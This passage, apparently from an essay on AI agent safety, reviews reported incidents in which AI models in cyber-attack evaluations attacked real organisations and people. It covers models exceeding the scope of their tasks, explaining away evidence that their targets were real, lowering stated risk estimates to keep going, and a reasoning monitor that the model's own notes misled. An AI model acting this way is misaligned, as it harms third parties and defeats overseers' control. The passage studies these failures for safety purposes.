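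The order also says that the speed of automated trading can turn a manageable error into an extreme event, so a firm's controls have to keep pace with its trading. Knight's trading had become far faster than the people who supervised it. A more capable supervisor would have helped, but a faster router under the same supervisors would have lost the money sooner. The risk of losing hundreds of millions of dollars should have given Knight a far stronger motive to prevent the accident than the $12 million penalty that the SEC (2013) announced, its first under the rule on controls for market access. So an agent that bears nearly all the losses from an accident can still fail to leave a safety margin if it hasn't noticed that it needs one.

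### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Anthropic tests how well its models can attack computer systems by giving them exercises on simulated networks. In July 2026 it disclosed that some models had entered the systems of three real organisations during these exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models were told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the outside company that built the tests had left them connected. The incidents occurred in six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed. The models ran without the safeguards in its released products.

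Anthropic first described this mainly as a failure of information, "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models' values. (A harness is the software that connects a model to its task and tools.) The models had orders to attack whatever they found, and they had been given false information about where they were. On this account, a model with the same values would have behaved acceptably if it had known where it was.

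In September Anthropic revised its explanation after finding a fourth incident in transcripts that its first search had missed and examining the original three much more closely. It now attributed the incidents to biased reasoning, which led the models to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and to recklessness in pursuing the task. It also said that it should not have drawn strong conclusions about the models' beliefs from what they had written.

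The evidence is strongest for Claude Mythos 5, one of the models involved. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the incident, in isolation, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly treated the evidence as real in its written reasoning for only 1% of its actions. It attributed the evidence to a simulation for 72% of its actions and did not address the question for the rest.

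So the model had the information and could interpret it correctly, but it reached different conclusions during the task. This looks like a failure of attention, but not one caused by having too much to do. Each run lasted 10 to 34 hours, which was plenty of time to test whether the internet was real, but Mythos 5 never did so systematically.

Another model, which Anthropic had built for internal research, did stop to test whether it was on the real internet. It spent about 50,000 tokens and still concluded that it was inside a replica of the whole internet. When Anthropic replayed that stretch of reasoning many times, the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75% of the time. A majority vote among copies would not have corrected the error. If eleven copies each had a 75% chance of being wrong and voted independently, the majority would be wrong 97% of the time. In the terms of *The Hot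 Mess of AI*, the error was mostly bias rather than variance.

A different experiment seems closer to the everyday meaning of attention. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and then let Mythos 5 continue:

| Turns between the reminder and the next decision | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
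| No reminder | 0% |

Three turns later, the reminder was still in the model's context window, but it had less effect than the model's own recent activity. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect. A larger window would not help, because the reminder already fit. Training might help, as might software that repeats the reminder before every risky step.

The experiments also suggest that an agent may not be careful even if it knows how uncertain it is, because it may adjust its estimate to fit its plan. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 for the probability that its target was real, it answered 5%. Asked why it was continuing, it lowered the figure to 1–2% and carried on. When Anthropic put the same kind of question throughout the transcript, the model withdrew its admission of possible harm in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. An agent that takes 14 independent 5% risks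 of harming someone is more likely than not to harm someone.

Unambiguous information did help. When told directly that the target was on the public internet, Mythos 5 stopped pursuing its original route in every replay, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The original exercise gave the internal research model no way to decline its task. When Anthropic rewrote the instructions to let it end an impossible task without penalty, it did so in every replay within four turns of losing its assigned target.

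That model had stopped by itself in the original run after recognising the name of a real company, which Anthropic described as a hopeful sign. In replays from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so one careful act is weak evidence that an agent is careful. If its chance of stopping were the same and independent in each stretch of ten actions, it would take about 120 actions to reach an even chance of having stopped, but if its decisions were linked, it might never stop.

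Anthropic found no sign of any goal beyond the assigned task. But a harmless goal can still cause harm if the agent pursues it with too little regard for anything else, as when a driver speeds to arrive on time. Anthropic did find recklessness, which suggests a failure of goals in this sense. The company was assessing its own product, and METR has begun an independent investigation.

### When the internet access was intended

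A similar case in Britain helps to separate information from goals, because nobody had mistakenly told the models that they were offline. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had deliberately given them internet access. It ran one exercise 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs a model acted without permission against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

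Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts Mythos 5's share at nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. In the July review the rate was about one in 23,500. A single figure for risk per run would have been badly wrong for both. Most of the danger came from a few exercises in which the model could reach the real world and struggled to complete the task as intended. Nobody had marked those exercises as dangerous beforehand.

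Anthropic replayed this incident too. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that the model began the attack in 83% of replays, but in only 13% when researchers edited its notes beforehand to point out that it could hurt real people. Such information had little effect once the attack was under way. The model then stopped by itself in 2% of replays, and in 5% when researchers added explicit evidence that the people were real.

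*Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) reports that the British institute also found that the model, when asked whether continuing would cause harm, often acknowledged the risk and continued. This is the clearest evidence that the model knew about a gap and decided to accept it. It isn't conclusive, because the model also frequently described real targets as simulated in its reasoning. Three other models that Anthropic tested from the same point began the attack in 0% to 13% of replays, so the behaviour isn't an unavoidable result of being capable or having limited attention.

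Newer models also did better in simulated versions of these incidents. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 33% and another new model, Claude Opus 5, in 31%. The newer models took these actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. It is hard to tell from such a test how they would behave if they mistook a real environment for a simulation.

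### The people and programs that watch

The supervisors' attention failed in all of these tests. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the incidents at different organisations had different causes, but "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored." Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered hadn't detected anything until Anthropic contacted them. Watching every run in real time would have taken resources, and the testers, like Knight's staff, had not realised how much they needed to do it.

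AI can supply much of this attention. Anthropic's wider search covered about 481 million transcripts, more than any team of people could have read. Simple programs picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents again and nothing else as serious.

But a monitor can make the same mistake as the model it monitors. Anthropic tested several monitors on the transcripts from the first three incidents. Its new monitors, which block attempts to leave a test environment, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Another set, which read the models' written reasoning afterwards to look for sabotage and extreme recklessness, missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's reasoning led them to conclude that its environment was simulated and that nobody was being harmed.
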